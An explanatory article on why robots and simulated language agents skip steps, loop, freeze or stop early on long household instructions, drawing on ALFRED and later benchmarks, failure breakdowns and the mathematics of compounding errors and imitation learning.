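# Why robots and simulated agents skip steps or get stuck on long instructions

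## How an embodied language agent works, and what skipping and stalling mean

An embodied language agent is a robot, or a character in a simulated world, that carries out instructions in ordinary language by acting in its surroundings. Even a short instruction, such as "tidy the kitchen", usually takes a lot of work. Researchers call a task long-horizon when it needs many actions and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Language models entered robotics in 2022 as planners that chose among movements engineers had prepared. By 2026 the strongest general-purpose models could also control a robot arm directly, though unreliably, as Dong, Xia and colleagues recount in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of the field.

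These agents still fail on long instructions in a few familiar ways. They skip a step, repeat an action that has no effect, stand still, or report that a job is finished when it isn't.

### The observe-and-act cycle

The agent begins with an instruction and a first observation, usually camera images together with readings of the robot's own joints and gripper. It chooses an action. The robot or the simulator executes it, a new observation comes back, and the agent chooses again. Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, write the choice in roughly this form:

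$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, \ell), \qquad h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, \ldots, o_t)$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $o_t$ the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $h_t$ the history of everything observed and done so far. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives each available action a probability. The full version adds notes on the task, taken from a recorded demonstration. The action "stop" is always available. The attempt ends when the agent chooses "stop" or uses up its step budget, the number of actions a test allows before it cuts the attempt off and counts it as failed. In EBench, a simulated test of robot manipulation, the budget is between 1,500 and 5,000 steps of a thirtieth of a second each, and the agent is not told the budget.

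Actions vary widely in size. One agent's action is a quarter turn to the left, while another's is "open the drawer", which takes the robot some time. Some actions move nothing and only fetch a new camera image.

The formula leaves out whether the action worked. The result arrives as another observation, which some part of the system has to interpret. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the cycle into five functions: perceive the current state, anticipate what an action would do, plan, act, and verify. Verification ends in a verdict, such as continue, success, retry, replan or fail. In Dong and colleagues' version, the software around the model compares the new evidence with the current sub-goal (one stage of the task, such as "pick up the knife"), writes the outcome to memory and calls the model again. A single model may perform several of these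 functions at once, in which case the verdict never appears as a separate output and an observer can only infer it from what the robot does next.

### Three designs

The simplest design to describe is a single network, trained end to end, that takes in images and words and outputs actions, without developers specifying the steps in between. Shridhar, Han and colleagues (2019) built a small network like this in *ALFRED*, the household benchmark used in the example below. At each step, the network gives each word of the instruction a weight, combines the weighted words with the current image and its own previous action, and outputs one of 13 actions, along with an outline of the object to act on if the action needs one. It has only 512 numbers in which to store information about earlier steps. The modern counterpart is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and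 an instruction directly into robot movements. Developers usually start with a large model already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

In the second design, a language model acts as the planner by choosing which skill to run next, and other software handles the movement. A skill is a ready-made action that the model can call by name. SayCan, from 2022, weighted each candidate skill by a learned estimate of whether it could succeed from the current state. Inner Monologue, from the same year, added feedback after every skill so that the planner could detect a failed grasp. Dong and colleagues observe that in these systems and most of their successors before 2026, a skill counts as finished when its software returns control.

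A current example is the humanoid that Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe in *HomeBody*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, directs the robot using a small library of skills (navigate, pick, place, open a drawer, pick from a drawer) and relies on a stored map of the room for whatever is out of view. The planner can also write a short program that combines several skills, and the model may then receive no further information until the program fails or ends. Skills can also be minimal. Yao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra specify successive positions for the gripper, while other software only filled in the path between them.

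The third design puts a planner above a VLA. Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, reduce systems of this type to a short algorithm:

1. The planner receives the instruction, the current view and whatever the memory retains of earlier ones.
2. It issues a sub-goal in words, such as "put the slice in the microwave".
3. The VLA moves the robot, choosing each movement from the current observation and that sub-goal.
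4. When a termination condition holds, control returns to the planner, which issues the next sub-goal.

The termination condition determines when the robot moves on from a sub-goal. It may be a fixed timer, a detector that checks whether the sub-goal is complete, or the planner's advance guess of how long the movement will take.

Hu and colleagues give two reasons for adding the planner. VLAs learn mostly from short recordings, so long tasks fall outside what they have practised, and training on movement often damages the underlying model's ability to reason. In *π0.7* (2026), the robotics company Physical Intelligence describes a demonstration of its VLA that shows how step-by-step instructions help. A robot told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer did part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person dictated each step, and the company then trained a planner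 to supply those steps.

All three designs are in use in 2026. Google DeepMind sells the layered version. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that works out the steps, directs a VLA and tracks progress until the task is done. The reasoning model can also work without a VLA. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) connect it to the built-in navigation and arm functions of Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot, which makes it a planner of the second kind. The label "end to end" has also become imprecise. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a single neural system that runs a humanoid from camera pixels to whole-body motion, but the system has three layers: one for goals, one that sets joint positions 200 times a second, and one for balance at 1,000 times a second. The top layer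 passes its goals down as numerical codes, so a person watching has no written list of steps to check.

Researchers are increasingly using general-purpose models that operate the robot through tools, code or direct commands. By Dong and colleagues' count, such work made up roughly one in a hundred of each month's robotics papers at the start of 2026, and 4.5% by October.

### A hot potato slice on the counter

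One task from ALFRED is enough to show how each failure looks. The instruction is "put a hot potato slice on the counter", and it breaks into five sub-goals:

1. find the knife and pick it up;
2. slice the potato;
3. carry a slice to the microwave;
4. heat it;
5. put it on the counter.

The agent must hold the knife before it can slice, slice before it can carry a slice, and put the slice in the microwave before it can heat it. These dependencies are built into the kitchen, so an agent that tries to slice with empty hands fails. Only the instruction requires the agent to heat the slice before putting it on the counter. The agent can put a cold slice there as easily as a hot one, so nothing in the kitchen stops it from breaking this rule.

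The list also leaves out some actions. The instruction never mentions putting the knife down, but all three people who wrote step-by-step directions for one demonstration of this task had the robot do so before picking up the slice. Heating the slice involves opening the microwave door, putting the slice in, closing the door, switching the microwave on and off, opening the door again and taking the slice out.

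Shridhar and colleagues judge the outcome by four goal conditions that must be true at the end: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the hot slice is the one on the counter. The fourth is needed because an agent could heat one slice and put a different one on the counter, which would meet the first three conditions but fail the task.

A *skip* occurs when the agent moves on without achieving a required sub-goal. For example, it cuts the potato, walks past the microwave and puts a cold slice on the counter. It also skips the heating if it puts the slice in the microwave but takes it out without switching the microwave on. At this point, the agent could still fix the mistake by picking up the slice and going back to the microwave.

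An agent *stalls* when it keeps acting, or stands still, without getting closer to the goal. A stall is a *loop* if the agent repeats the same action or a short cycle of actions, such as opening and closing a microwave. ALFRED ends an attempt after more than 10 failed actions, such as walking into a wall or trying to pick up a counter top. Opening and closing the microwave does not count as a failure because the door moves as commanded, so this loop can continue until the agent reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

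In a *freeze*, the robot stands in front of the microwave with the slice in its gripper and does not move. Freezes can occur in physical robots and in simulations whose clock keeps running while the model computes. ALFRED cannot represent a freeze properly because its simulator pauses until the agent chooses its next action, and "wait" is not among the 13 actions.

A *premature stop* occurs when the agent ends the task or reports success while goal conditions are unmet. For example, it may take the hot slice out of the microwave and stop before putting it on the counter. It may also put down a cold slice and stop, in which case the attempt contains both a skip and a premature stop. Distinguishing the two is useful because the agent can still repair a skipped step until it stops.

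### How one misjudgement produces both

Skipping and looping often have the same cause. Shridhar and colleagues point out that the view just before an object goes into the microwave closely resembles the view just after it comes out. An agent that relies on the view alone has to guess which of the two moments it is in, and a wrong guess can make it either skip the heating or repeat it.

| | The agent treats the slice as cold | The agent treats the slice as hot |
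|---|---|---|
| **The slice is cold** | Heats it, correctly | Carries it to the counter: a skip |
| **The slice is hot** | Heats it again: a loop | Carries it to the counter, correctly |

Shridhar and colleagues saw a loop like the one in the lower row when their agent heated the same egg several times.

If a designer makes the agent gather more evidence before moving on, but the evidence is still just as poor, the agent will skip fewer steps and get stuck in loops more often. Requiring less evidence has the opposite effect. Only better evidence, or a better record of what has already happened, reduces both problems.

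The same error can occur wherever a system decides that a step is over. When a planner directs a VLA, a termination condition that triggers too early sends the robot on without the heated slice. If the condition never triggers, the planner keeps issuing a sub-goal that is already complete. Triggering too early on the last step causes a premature stop. Dong and colleagues say that systems in which a general model directs learned movement are weakest at judging whether a step has succeeded. Hansen and Xu rank knowing when a task is done among the hardest challenges in robotics, even though they have a product to sell. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a broad evaluation of that model, also reports that it has trouble verifying physical success and identifying which condition remains unmet.

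Agents can also skip steps or stall for reasons other than misjudged completion. If the planner omits the heating step from its list, the agent will skip it however well the cameras work, and an arm may stay still because the model has not yet produced its next output.

### Partial observation, imitation learning and irreversible actions

The misjudgement is easy to make because the agent has only partial observation, meaning it senses only what its sensors can detect from where it stands. The knife may be in a drawer, and a slice behind a closed microwave door is out of sight. The agent has to keep track of what it cannot see through its task state, the record of what it has done, what remains and which rules apply. In principle, the history $h_t$ is enough to tell whether the potato has been heated, since it includes the moment when the agent switched the microwave on, but the network has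 to retain that information and use it. The VLA in the algorithm of Hu and colleagues receives only the present view and the present sub-goal, with no history, so the planner and its memory have to keep track of the task state.

In imitation learning, developers train an agent to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. Given the images up to some moment, the network should output what the expert did next. In ALFRED, the expert was a planning program that knew every object's location and condition, and Shridhar and colleagues discarded any run in which an action failed. The recordings therefore never show the expert retrying a missed grasp or opening the same microwave three times, so an agent that gets into such a situation has no example to follow. A known remedy is to let the agent act during training and have the expert show the right action from wherever the agent ends up. In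 ALFRED, this requires computing a new plan each time, and sometimes no plan exists.

That happens when an action is irreversible. For example, if an agent told to put a clean apple in the refrigerator slices the only apple in the room, it can't make the apple whole again. Software agents can sometimes return to a saved page or an earlier version of a file. But after a failed physical action, as Chen and colleagues stress, an agent has to recover from the state it has actually produced, with some options already gone. Repeating an action in a loop can also remove options, since repeated microwaving would ruin a real potato slice even though it doesn't damage the simulated egg.

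## How ALFRED and later benchmarks reveal missing steps

To count how often agents skip steps or get stuck, researchers need many tasks whose outcomes a computer can check. ALFRED has provided such tasks since 2019, and several later benchmarks reuse them in other forms.

### What ALFRED contains

ALFRED pairs 25,743 written instructions with 8,055 demonstrations, which average 50 actions. The demonstrations take place in 120 simulated rooms, 30 each of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. At least three people watched a video of each demonstration, and each wrote a one-sentence goal and directions for every stage. Researchers can give an agent both or only the goal. Agents usually score a few points higher with the directions, so comparisons between results need to account for whether the agents had them.

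Every ALFRED task belongs to one of seven types. In three, the agent has to heat, cool or clean an object before putting it somewhere. In the other four, it moves one object, moves two objects of the same kind, puts an object in a container and moves the container, or examines an object under a lamp.

The agent has 13 actions. Five turn it, tilt its camera or move it forward, seven handle objects (pick up, put, open, close, switch on, switch off and slice), and the last is Stop. The limit of 1,000 steps is 20 times the length of an average demonstration, so an agent that reaches it has almost certainly stalled.

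Shridhar and colleagues held back about 3,000 instructions for the final test. Half are set in rooms that also appear in the training data ("seen"), and half in eight new rooms ("unseen"). Researchers usually study errors on a smaller validation set, which is split the same way.

### What the scores count

ALFRED's main score is task success, which is 1 if every goal condition holds at the end of the attempt and 0 otherwise. Goal-condition success, which gives partial credit, is the share of a task's conditions that hold at the end, averaged over all attempts. Tasks have 2.55 conditions on average.

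Suppose the agent slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter. It meets the two conditions that a potato is sliced and a slice is on the counter, but not the two that involve heat. Task success is 0 and goal-condition success is 2/4, or 50%.

Each score also has a path-weighted version, which penalises wasted actions:

$$p_s = s \times \frac{L^*}{\max(L^*, \hat{L})}$$

Here $s$ is the original score, $L^*$ the number of actions in the expert's demonstration and $\hat{L}$ the number the agent took. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the expert gets half the credit. Only this score reflects a harmless loop, such as putting the egg in the microwave several times. One unnecessary round of heating takes about seven actions. On a 50-action task, it would lower a perfect score from 1 to 50/57, or about 0.88, and leave task success unchanged. Wandering around the kitchen for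 seven steps would lower the score by the same amount, so you can't identify a loop from the score alone.

Partial credit is also flawed because an agent can earn some of it without following instructions. Shridhar and colleagues trained one version of their network without any instructions. In unseen validation rooms, it reached 6.5% goal-condition success just by handling objects in ways familiar from training, while their best version, which received all the instructions, reached 6.9%.

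### Handing over in the middle of a task

When an agent fails early in a task, the full attempt reveals little about how it handles later steps. An agent that never finds the knife, for example, never reaches the step that uses the microwave. Shridhar and colleagues addressed this by testing sub-goals individually. Software replays the expert's actions up to a chosen point, and the agent then has to complete the next sub-goal. To test whether the agent can find the potato, the software first moves the agent to the knife and has it pick the knife up. The agent has the full instruction and has processed every image from the replay.

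These are the path-weighted results for the original network with progress monitoring, an addition that trains it to estimate how much of the task it has done:

| Sub-goal | Seen rooms (%) | Unseen rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a place | 51 | 22 |
| Pick up | 32 | 21 |
| Put down | 81 | 46 |
| Slice | 25 | 12 |
| Heat | 85 | 89 |
| Cool | 88 | 92 |
| Clean | 81 | 57 |
| Switch on or off | 100 | 32 |
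| **Average** | **68** | **46** |

On whole validation tasks, the same network succeeded 3.7% of the time in seen rooms and never in unseen ones. Five people used a keyboard and mouse to try 100 of the test instructions in unseen rooms and succeeded on 91%.

The contrast is sharpest for heating. The network could heat an object in more than 80% of handovers, yet it completed only 1.9% of heat-and-place tasks in seen rooms and none in unseen ones. This is partly because a task contains 7.5 sub-goals on average and the agent must complete them all. But the replay also makes the test easier than the full task, because it leaves the agent in front of a microwave with food in its hand and little else to do. A version of the network without instructions did just as well at heating, with 87% and 86%. A high score on this sub-goal therefore means that the agent can operate a microwave. An agent that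 skips the heating usually goes wrong earlier, when it picks up the slice and heads for the counter.

### How success rose from 4% to 65%

Scores on the full test have risen a lot since then, as Qian, He and colleagues show in *ESCAPE* (2026). Their agent has the best result in their comparison. The selected results below show task success for agents that received the step-by-step directions.

| Agent | Main idea | Seen rooms (%) | Unseen rooms (%) |
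|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | One network from images to actions | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| E.T. | A larger single network | 38.4 | 8.6 |
| FILM | Separate modules and a map | 27.7 | 26.5 |
| Prompter | A language model that suggests where to look | 51.2 | 45.3 |
| DISCO | A better map and finer control of movement | 59.5 | 56.5 |
| ThinkBot | A language model that fills gaps in the directions | 62.7 | 57.8 |
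| ESCAPE | A longer-lasting map and more flexible routes | 65.1 | 60.8 |

Larger networks trained end to end improved results mostly in rooms seen during training. FILM, which splits the work among modules, brought the big improvement in unseen rooms. One module builds a top-down map and marks each object on it, so the agent can return to a potato that is no longer in view. FILM did worse than the end-to-end network E.T. in seen rooms but three times as well in unseen ones.

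FILM also relies on hand-written templates for most of its planning. Two small language models use the instruction to identify which of the seven task types applies, which object to move, where to put it and whether to slice it. The template for that task type then supplies the steps. For a heat-and-place task, the steps are to pick up the object, heat it in the microwave and put it at its destination. If the agent identifies the task type correctly, its plan cannot omit the heating. Qian and colleagues use the same module. Some of the rise from 4% to 65% is therefore due to ALFRED having only seven task types, whereas a robot in someone's home would not have a fixed list of tasks.

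Qian and colleagues improved the agent's map and how the agent uses it. Their agent divides the room into a grid of 100 by 100 squares, each the size of one step, and updates a description of every square as it moves. When they stopped it from carrying that description over from one moment to the next, success in unseen validation rooms fell from 61.3% to 27.2%. The agent also switches to nearer targets on the way, so if it is walking to one potato and another comes within reach, it takes the second. This matters more for efficiency than for success. In seen test rooms, the agent's task success was only 2.4 percentage points higher than ThinkBot's, but its path-weighted success was 52.4%, up from ThinkBot's 32.0%.

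Given only the goal sentence, the agent still completes 61.2% of tasks in seen rooms and 56.0% in unseen ones. *RePlan-Bot* (2026), published a month later, reports a lower rate of 49.2% in seen rooms.

Agents that let a large language model write the plan have generally scored lower, but they need far less training data. LLM-Planner, the first of them to attract attention on ALFRED, completed about 15% of test tasks in 2023. Zhai, Sha and Li (2026), in *AtomTree*, reached 39.9% in seen rooms and 41.2% in unseen ones without training on any ALFRED demonstrations. Their planner breaks a goal into smaller ones as it goes, and the largest gain came from giving it a written list of the objects it had seen and the actions it had tried. They also write that the best ALFRED methods remain below 50%, but Qian and colleagues had already shown otherwise. A language model helps most visibly when data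 are scarce. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *OPEx*, gave their GPT-4 agent examples from 70 demonstrations and trained FILM on the same 70. In unseen validation rooms, their agent completed 38% of tasks and FILM completed none.

The newest general-purpose models may have closed the gap. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 20 ALFRED tasks in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* GPT-6 Astra completed 15 tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 14, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 seven, and Claude Opus 5.5 three. None of the three open-weight models completed more than one. Each model had eight rounds to write short programs that could call ready-made functions for searching and navigating. This setup differs from the official test, and the sample is small. With one attempt at each task, 15 successes out of 20 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from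 about 51% to 91%.

### Separating failures of seeing, planning and acting

You can't tell from a success rate which part of an agent failed. One way to find out is to replace a part with a perfect version, or remove it, and measure how much the success rate changes. Shi and colleagues tested an agent in which GPT-4 wrote the plan and chose the skills. The agent completed 35.9% of tasks in unseen validation rooms. When they replaced the agent's distance estimates and object outlines with the simulator's true values, success rose to 59.4%. When they removed the planner, success fell to 30.6%.

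Vision was clearly the bigger problem for this agent, although about four in ten tasks still failed when vision was perfect. The planner probably matters more than the five-point drop suggests, because the part of the agent that chose skills also used GPT-4 and could do some of the planning. Small differences in this experiment deserve little weight. Success rose slightly when Shi and colleagues removed the module that summarised observations, and again when they removed one that remembered where the agent had sliced something.

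Two years later, Qian and colleagues got a very different result for their own agent. Giving it true object outlines raised its success only from 62.3% to 62.6% in seen rooms and from 61.3% to 63.8% in unseen ones. The comparison is not exact, because they corrected only the outlines the agent uses when it touches an object and left any errors in its map, while Shi and colleagues corrected the information that goes into the map. Still, failing to recognise the object in front of it no longer seems to hold the agent back much.

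The other way is to sort the failed attempts by cause. The table shows each cause as a percentage of all failures in unseen validation rooms. The numbers for FILM come from Shi and colleagues, and the last column shows Qian and colleagues' figures converted to the same base.

| Cause | FILM | Shi and colleagues | Qian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object not found | 26 | 27 | 6 |
| Object inside something closed | 16 | 12 | Not separate |
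| Collision while moving | 11 | 10 | 30 |
| Failed interaction with an object | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Misread instruction | 25 | Not counted | 50 |
| Other | 14 | 38 | 0 |

Misread instructions make up twice as large a share of failures for Qian and colleagues' agent as for FILM, though both use the same language module. FILM completes about a quarter of tasks in unseen test rooms. If it did about as well in the validation rooms, misread instructions ruined roughly 18% of its attempts, compared with 19% for Qian and colleagues' agent. The share is larger because better maps have removed many of the other failures, while the module makes about as many mistakes as before.

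When a language model writes the plan freely, planning becomes a larger source of error. Zhai and colleagues examined the failures of FLARE, a planner of this kind that learns from a few examples. They attributed 39% of failures to the plan on tasks whose correct plan has at most seven actions, and 69% of failures on tasks with longer plans.

So no single stage is the weak point of embodied agents in general. Even for one agent, failure counts can mislead, because each failed attempt gets one label, usually for whatever went wrong first. If an agent with poor perception cannot find the potato, the attempt counts as a perception failure, whether or not the agent would later have skipped the microwave. If it would have, the skip appears in the statistics only after its perception improves. Goal-condition success doesn't solve this problem because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it still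 mixes errors of understanding, perception, navigation and handling.

### ALFWorld and EB-ALFRED

ALFWorld removes the need to see and physically move by turning ALFRED's household tasks into text games. A sentence lists what is in a cabinet, and the agent acts through commands such as "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4". The agent still has to look in sensible places and do things in a workable order. Shi and colleagues' agent completed 73% of the games set in unseen rooms, and 84% when they divided the work between two models and gave the models rules written by people. One fact the original agent lacked was that it could hold only one object at a time.

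By 2025, small language models trained on ALFWorld were completing about 90% of the games. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, show that this proves little. They wrote a script that searches cabinets, drawers and other places in a fixed order, based on how often the object turned up there in the training games. At each place, it checks only whether the object is there. Once it has the object, it follows a template for the task type. The script completed all 134 unseen games, in under ten steps on average. The expert program that comes with ALFWorld completes 90.3%.

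Trained agents also receive a list of the actions available at each moment. "Take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on the list only if the bowl is in the cabinet, so an agent can tell from the list that the bowl is there. The strongest agent Chen and Chen tested completed 91.8% of unseen games under normal conditions. It completed 74.6% when they deleted every description of the room, 83.6% when they kept the descriptions but added false "take" actions to the list, and 23.9% when they deleted the descriptions and added the false actions.

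In another test by Chen and Chen, each attempt to handle an object had a 30% chance of having no effect, in which case the game replied "Nothing happens." The agent repeated the failed action in only 13 of 403 cases, but it still completed 87.3% of the games because it noticed the failures later, when the next action it needed was missing from the list. A failed attempt to heat a potato should be harder to catch this way, because the agent can still put the potato down cold. The script, which did not check results either, completed only 33.6% of games under these conditions. After Chen and Chen added an instruction to repeat any action that got the reply "Nothing happens," it completed all of them.

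ALFWorld also has a visual version, where a fixed script helps less because the agent has to recognise what it sees. In Huang and colleagues' test on 20 of those tasks, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded on 16, GPT-6 Astra on 14 and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine.

EB-ALFRED lies between the text games and the original benchmark. It is part of EmbodiedBench, a 2025 collection of 1,128 tasks for models that can interpret images. The model sees the room but acts through named skills such as "find", "pick up" and "slice", and one subset of the tasks tests long-horizon instructions. Because the skills are named, a person reading the record of an attempt can easily spot loops or notice that "turn on the microwave" never appears. *EmbodiExp* (2026) includes two long EB-ALFRED attempts in which an agent had trouble with the microwave and repeatedly went back to slicing. In a third, the agent kept trying to pick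 things up when it could not. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common such loops are.

### What the final state hides

ALFRED and its descendants mostly judge an attempt by how the room looks at the end. Quite different attempts can leave the same room behind, or rooms that earn the same score. Here are six endings to the potato task, with the scores that follow from its four goal conditions:

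| What the agent does after slicing the potato | Goal-condition success | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Walks past the microwave and puts a cold slice on the counter | 50% | Skip: never tried to heat it |
| Puts the slice in the microwave, does not switch it on, then puts the slice on the counter | 50% | Skip: tried and failed |
| Heats the slice and stops while holding it | 50% | Premature stop |
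| Heats one slice and puts another on the counter | 75% | Lost track of which slice was hot |
| Heats the slice three times and puts it on the counter | 100% | Loop |
| Heats the slice, leaves the microwave open and puts the slice on the counter | 100% | Skip that the score ignores |

The first three endings get the same score but need different fixes. An agent that never goes to the microwave needs a better plan or a better record of what remains. One that fails to switch the microwave on needs to check its work. One that stops while still holding the hot slice has done the difficult part but misjudged when the task was finished.

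In the last ending, the agent leaves out an action that no goal condition covers. ALFRED's written directions contain many of these, such as putting the knife on a particular counter, and an agent can ignore them and still get full marks. This may be fine in a simulator, but in a real kitchen a person might care a good deal about a step that leaves no visible trace.

A check of the final state can also miss steps done in the wrong order. Suppose someone tells a robot to wash a knife and then cut the lettuce with it. If the robot cuts the lettuce first and washes the knife afterwards, the knife still ends up clean and the lettuce cut, so the check detects no error.

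Partial credit can even rank a worse attempt above a better one. One ALFRED task that Huang and colleagues used required the agent to put a clean bar of soap in the bath. A DeepSeek model washed the soap and put it in the tub, but the simulator treats the tub and its basin as separate objects, and the goal required the basin. The model met only one of the three conditions, a lower score than an agent gets for serving the potato cold. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, but then moved the soap to the basin and met all three. Huang and colleagues could tell a wrong destination from a forgotten step because they had the full record of each model's actions.

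## Why success falls as instructions get longer

An agent can be fairly good at every stage of a task and still almost never finish it. One reason is that it has to get every stage right, so each added stage lowers its chance of finishing. The other is that one mistake makes the next more likely.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose a task has $n$ steps, the agent completes each with probability $p$, and the outcome of one step has no effect on the others. The chance of completing the first two is $p \times p$, and the chance of completing all of them is

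$$P(\text{whole task}) = p^n$$

An agent that gets 95% of steps right would complete 77% of five-step tasks, 60% of ten-step tasks and 8% of 50-step tasks.

ALFRED's original network is a good test of this formula because Shridhar and colleagues measured its success on both sub-goals and whole tasks. The network's average sub-goal score was 68% in seen rooms and 46% in unseen ones. At 7.5 sub-goals per task, the formula gives a whole-task success rate of $0.68^{7.5}$, or 5.5%, in seen rooms and $0.46^{7.5}$, or 0.3%, in unseen ones. The measured rates were 3.7% and 0%.

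The calculation is too rough to expect such a close match. The 68% average counts eight kinds of sub-goal equally, although most tasks involve several walks and at most one round of heating. It is also weighted by path length, which makes it lower than the true success rate. But replaying the expert's steps before each sub-goal makes the score higher than the agent would achieve alone.

Multiplying the scores of the sub-goals that a task contains fixes the averaging problem. To move a watch to a coffee table, the agent walks to the watch, picks it up, walks to the table and puts it down, which gives 0.51 × 0.32 × 0.51 × 0.81, or 6.7%. The table lists this product for all seven task types in seen rooms, leaving out any slicing, alongside the success rates that Shridhar and colleagues observed.

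| Task type | Sub-goals | Predicted (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine an object under a lamp | 4 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| Move one object | 4 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Cool and place | 6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Heat and place | 6 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Clean and place | 6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Fill a container and move it | 7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Move two objects | 8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Only about 30 of the 820 attempts succeeded, so some of this agreement is probably luck. Still, simple multiplication explains much of why this network did so badly on longer tasks. The hot potato slice is worse than anything in the table. ALFRED counts every walk and pick-up as a separate sub-goal, so the potato task has 11, and its predicted success rate is about one in 2,000.

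### Why small improvements matter so much

The formula can also be turned around to find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If steps succeed independently, an agent that gets 90% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task between six and seven steps long. At 99% per step, that length rises to 69 steps, and at 99.9% it rises to 693. The last improvement is less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress in language models seem to be slowing when it isn't.

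For tasks of 7.5 sub-goals, the rise in success on ALFRED from 4% to 65% corresponds to a rise from roughly 65% to 94% on each sub-goal. The agents still fail a third of the tasks because they fail roughly one sub-goal in 17.

Software shows the same effect at a higher level of skill. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) had models build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests, then ran 544 test plans on the finished products. A build passed only if it passed every plan. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. Products had 32 plans on average. If failures were independent, a model that passed 98% of plans would pass all 32 in $0.98^{32}$, or 52%, of builds, so the models did a little better than independence would predict. Across three releases of one model family, the share of builds that fully worked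 rose from 3% to 53% on the products Catasta made public. Under the same assumption, an improvement from about 90% to 98% on each plan would be enough to produce that rise.

### When steps are not independent

Catasta's models may have done better than the formula predicts because their failures were clustered in certain tasks. For example, a robot might do every step right in half of all kitchens and every step wrong in the other half, perhaps because of the lighting. Its average success on a single step would be 50%. The formula predicts that it would complete 3% of five-step tasks, but the robot would complete 50% of them, and 50% of 50-step tasks too. Whenever some tasks are easier than others, using the average $p$ in the formula underestimates success on long tasks. Retrying has a similar effect, since an agent that misses a grasp may still complete the step on another try.

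Other kinds of dependence make long tasks harder than the formula suggests. A robot can complete a step within the permitted tolerance and still make the next one harder. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) designed the simulated hospital chores in *HospitalBench* around this problem. Each chore has five scored sub-tasks, and the simulator never resets the room between them. If the robot parks an instrument trolley a few centimetres off its mark, every later grasp on the trolley has to shift by the same amount. In one chore, a card shows which forceps the surgeon wants to keep, but the model sees the card only in the first picture. The model has to write down the surgeon's choice because the robot must pick up the other pair in the next sub-task.

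Jena and colleagues ran three models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, for a total of 15 attempts on three chores. An attempt ended at the first failed sub-task. All 15 completed the first sub-task, which came with guidance, but only eight completed the second, four the third, and two the fourth and fifth. About half of the remaining attempts failed at each of the second, third and fourth sub-tasks. A hand-written program completed the same chores using the same robot commands, so the chores are possible. But 15 attempts are too few to rank the models, and Jena and colleagues have not yet run the failed sub-tasks on their own, so some of them may be hard regardless of what came before.

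### How imitation learning makes errors accumulate

Agents trained by imitation get worse after a mistake partly because flawless demonstrations like ALFRED's never show how to recover from one.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes $T$ actions, and the agent has a probability $\varepsilon$ of choosing wrongly in situations like those in the demonstrations. After its first wrong action, it may be in a situation that no demonstration covers. In the worst case, every action from then on is wrong too. The first mistake can come at any of the $T$ actions and can spoil up to $T$ of them, so the expected number of mistakes can be as high as

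$$\varepsilon \times T \times T = \varepsilon T^2$$

If mistakes were independent, an agent with error rate $\varepsilon$ would average only $\varepsilon T$ mistakes over $T$ actions. At a 1% error rate, that is half a mistake per attempt on a 50-action task, the average length in ALFRED, and one mistake on a 100-action task. If the agent never recovers from its first mistake, so that every later action is also wrong, it averages about 11 mistakes on the 50-action task and 37 on the 100-action task.

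This result is about the number of mistakes, whereas $p^n$ treats the first mistake as the end of the attempt. The difference matters in tasks that allow a few errors. ALFRED, for instance, allows ten failed actions, so an agent that bumps into a table once can continue, but one that keeps bumping into things because it has never seen the room from that angle will run out of chances. The worst case is also an upper bound, and an agent may make fewer mistakes if it can recover. For example, an agent that turns too far may see a familiar counter and turn back.

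The remedy of having the expert correct the agent during training is known as DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon published it in 2011:

1. Train the agent on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the agent act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add these examples to the training data, train again and repeat.

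The agent now practises recovering from its own mistakes, and its error rate reflects the situations it encounters. If recovering from a mistake takes a limited number of actions, the total error grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

The third step is difficult in ALFRED. When the task is only to walk somewhere, a program can find the right action from any position by recomputing the shortest path. An ALFRED expert needs a whole new plan, and there may be none if the agent has sliced an apple that had to stay whole. The written directions also still describe the old route. The mathematical guarantee is weaker here too, because a single irreversible mistake can make the entire task fail.

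### Language models and their own mistakes

Ross and Bagnell's argument applies less directly to a language-model planner, which has usually learned from far more than a set of robot demonstrations. But the planner has a related weakness, because its input contains a record of its past actions, including any mistakes, and that record influences what it does next.

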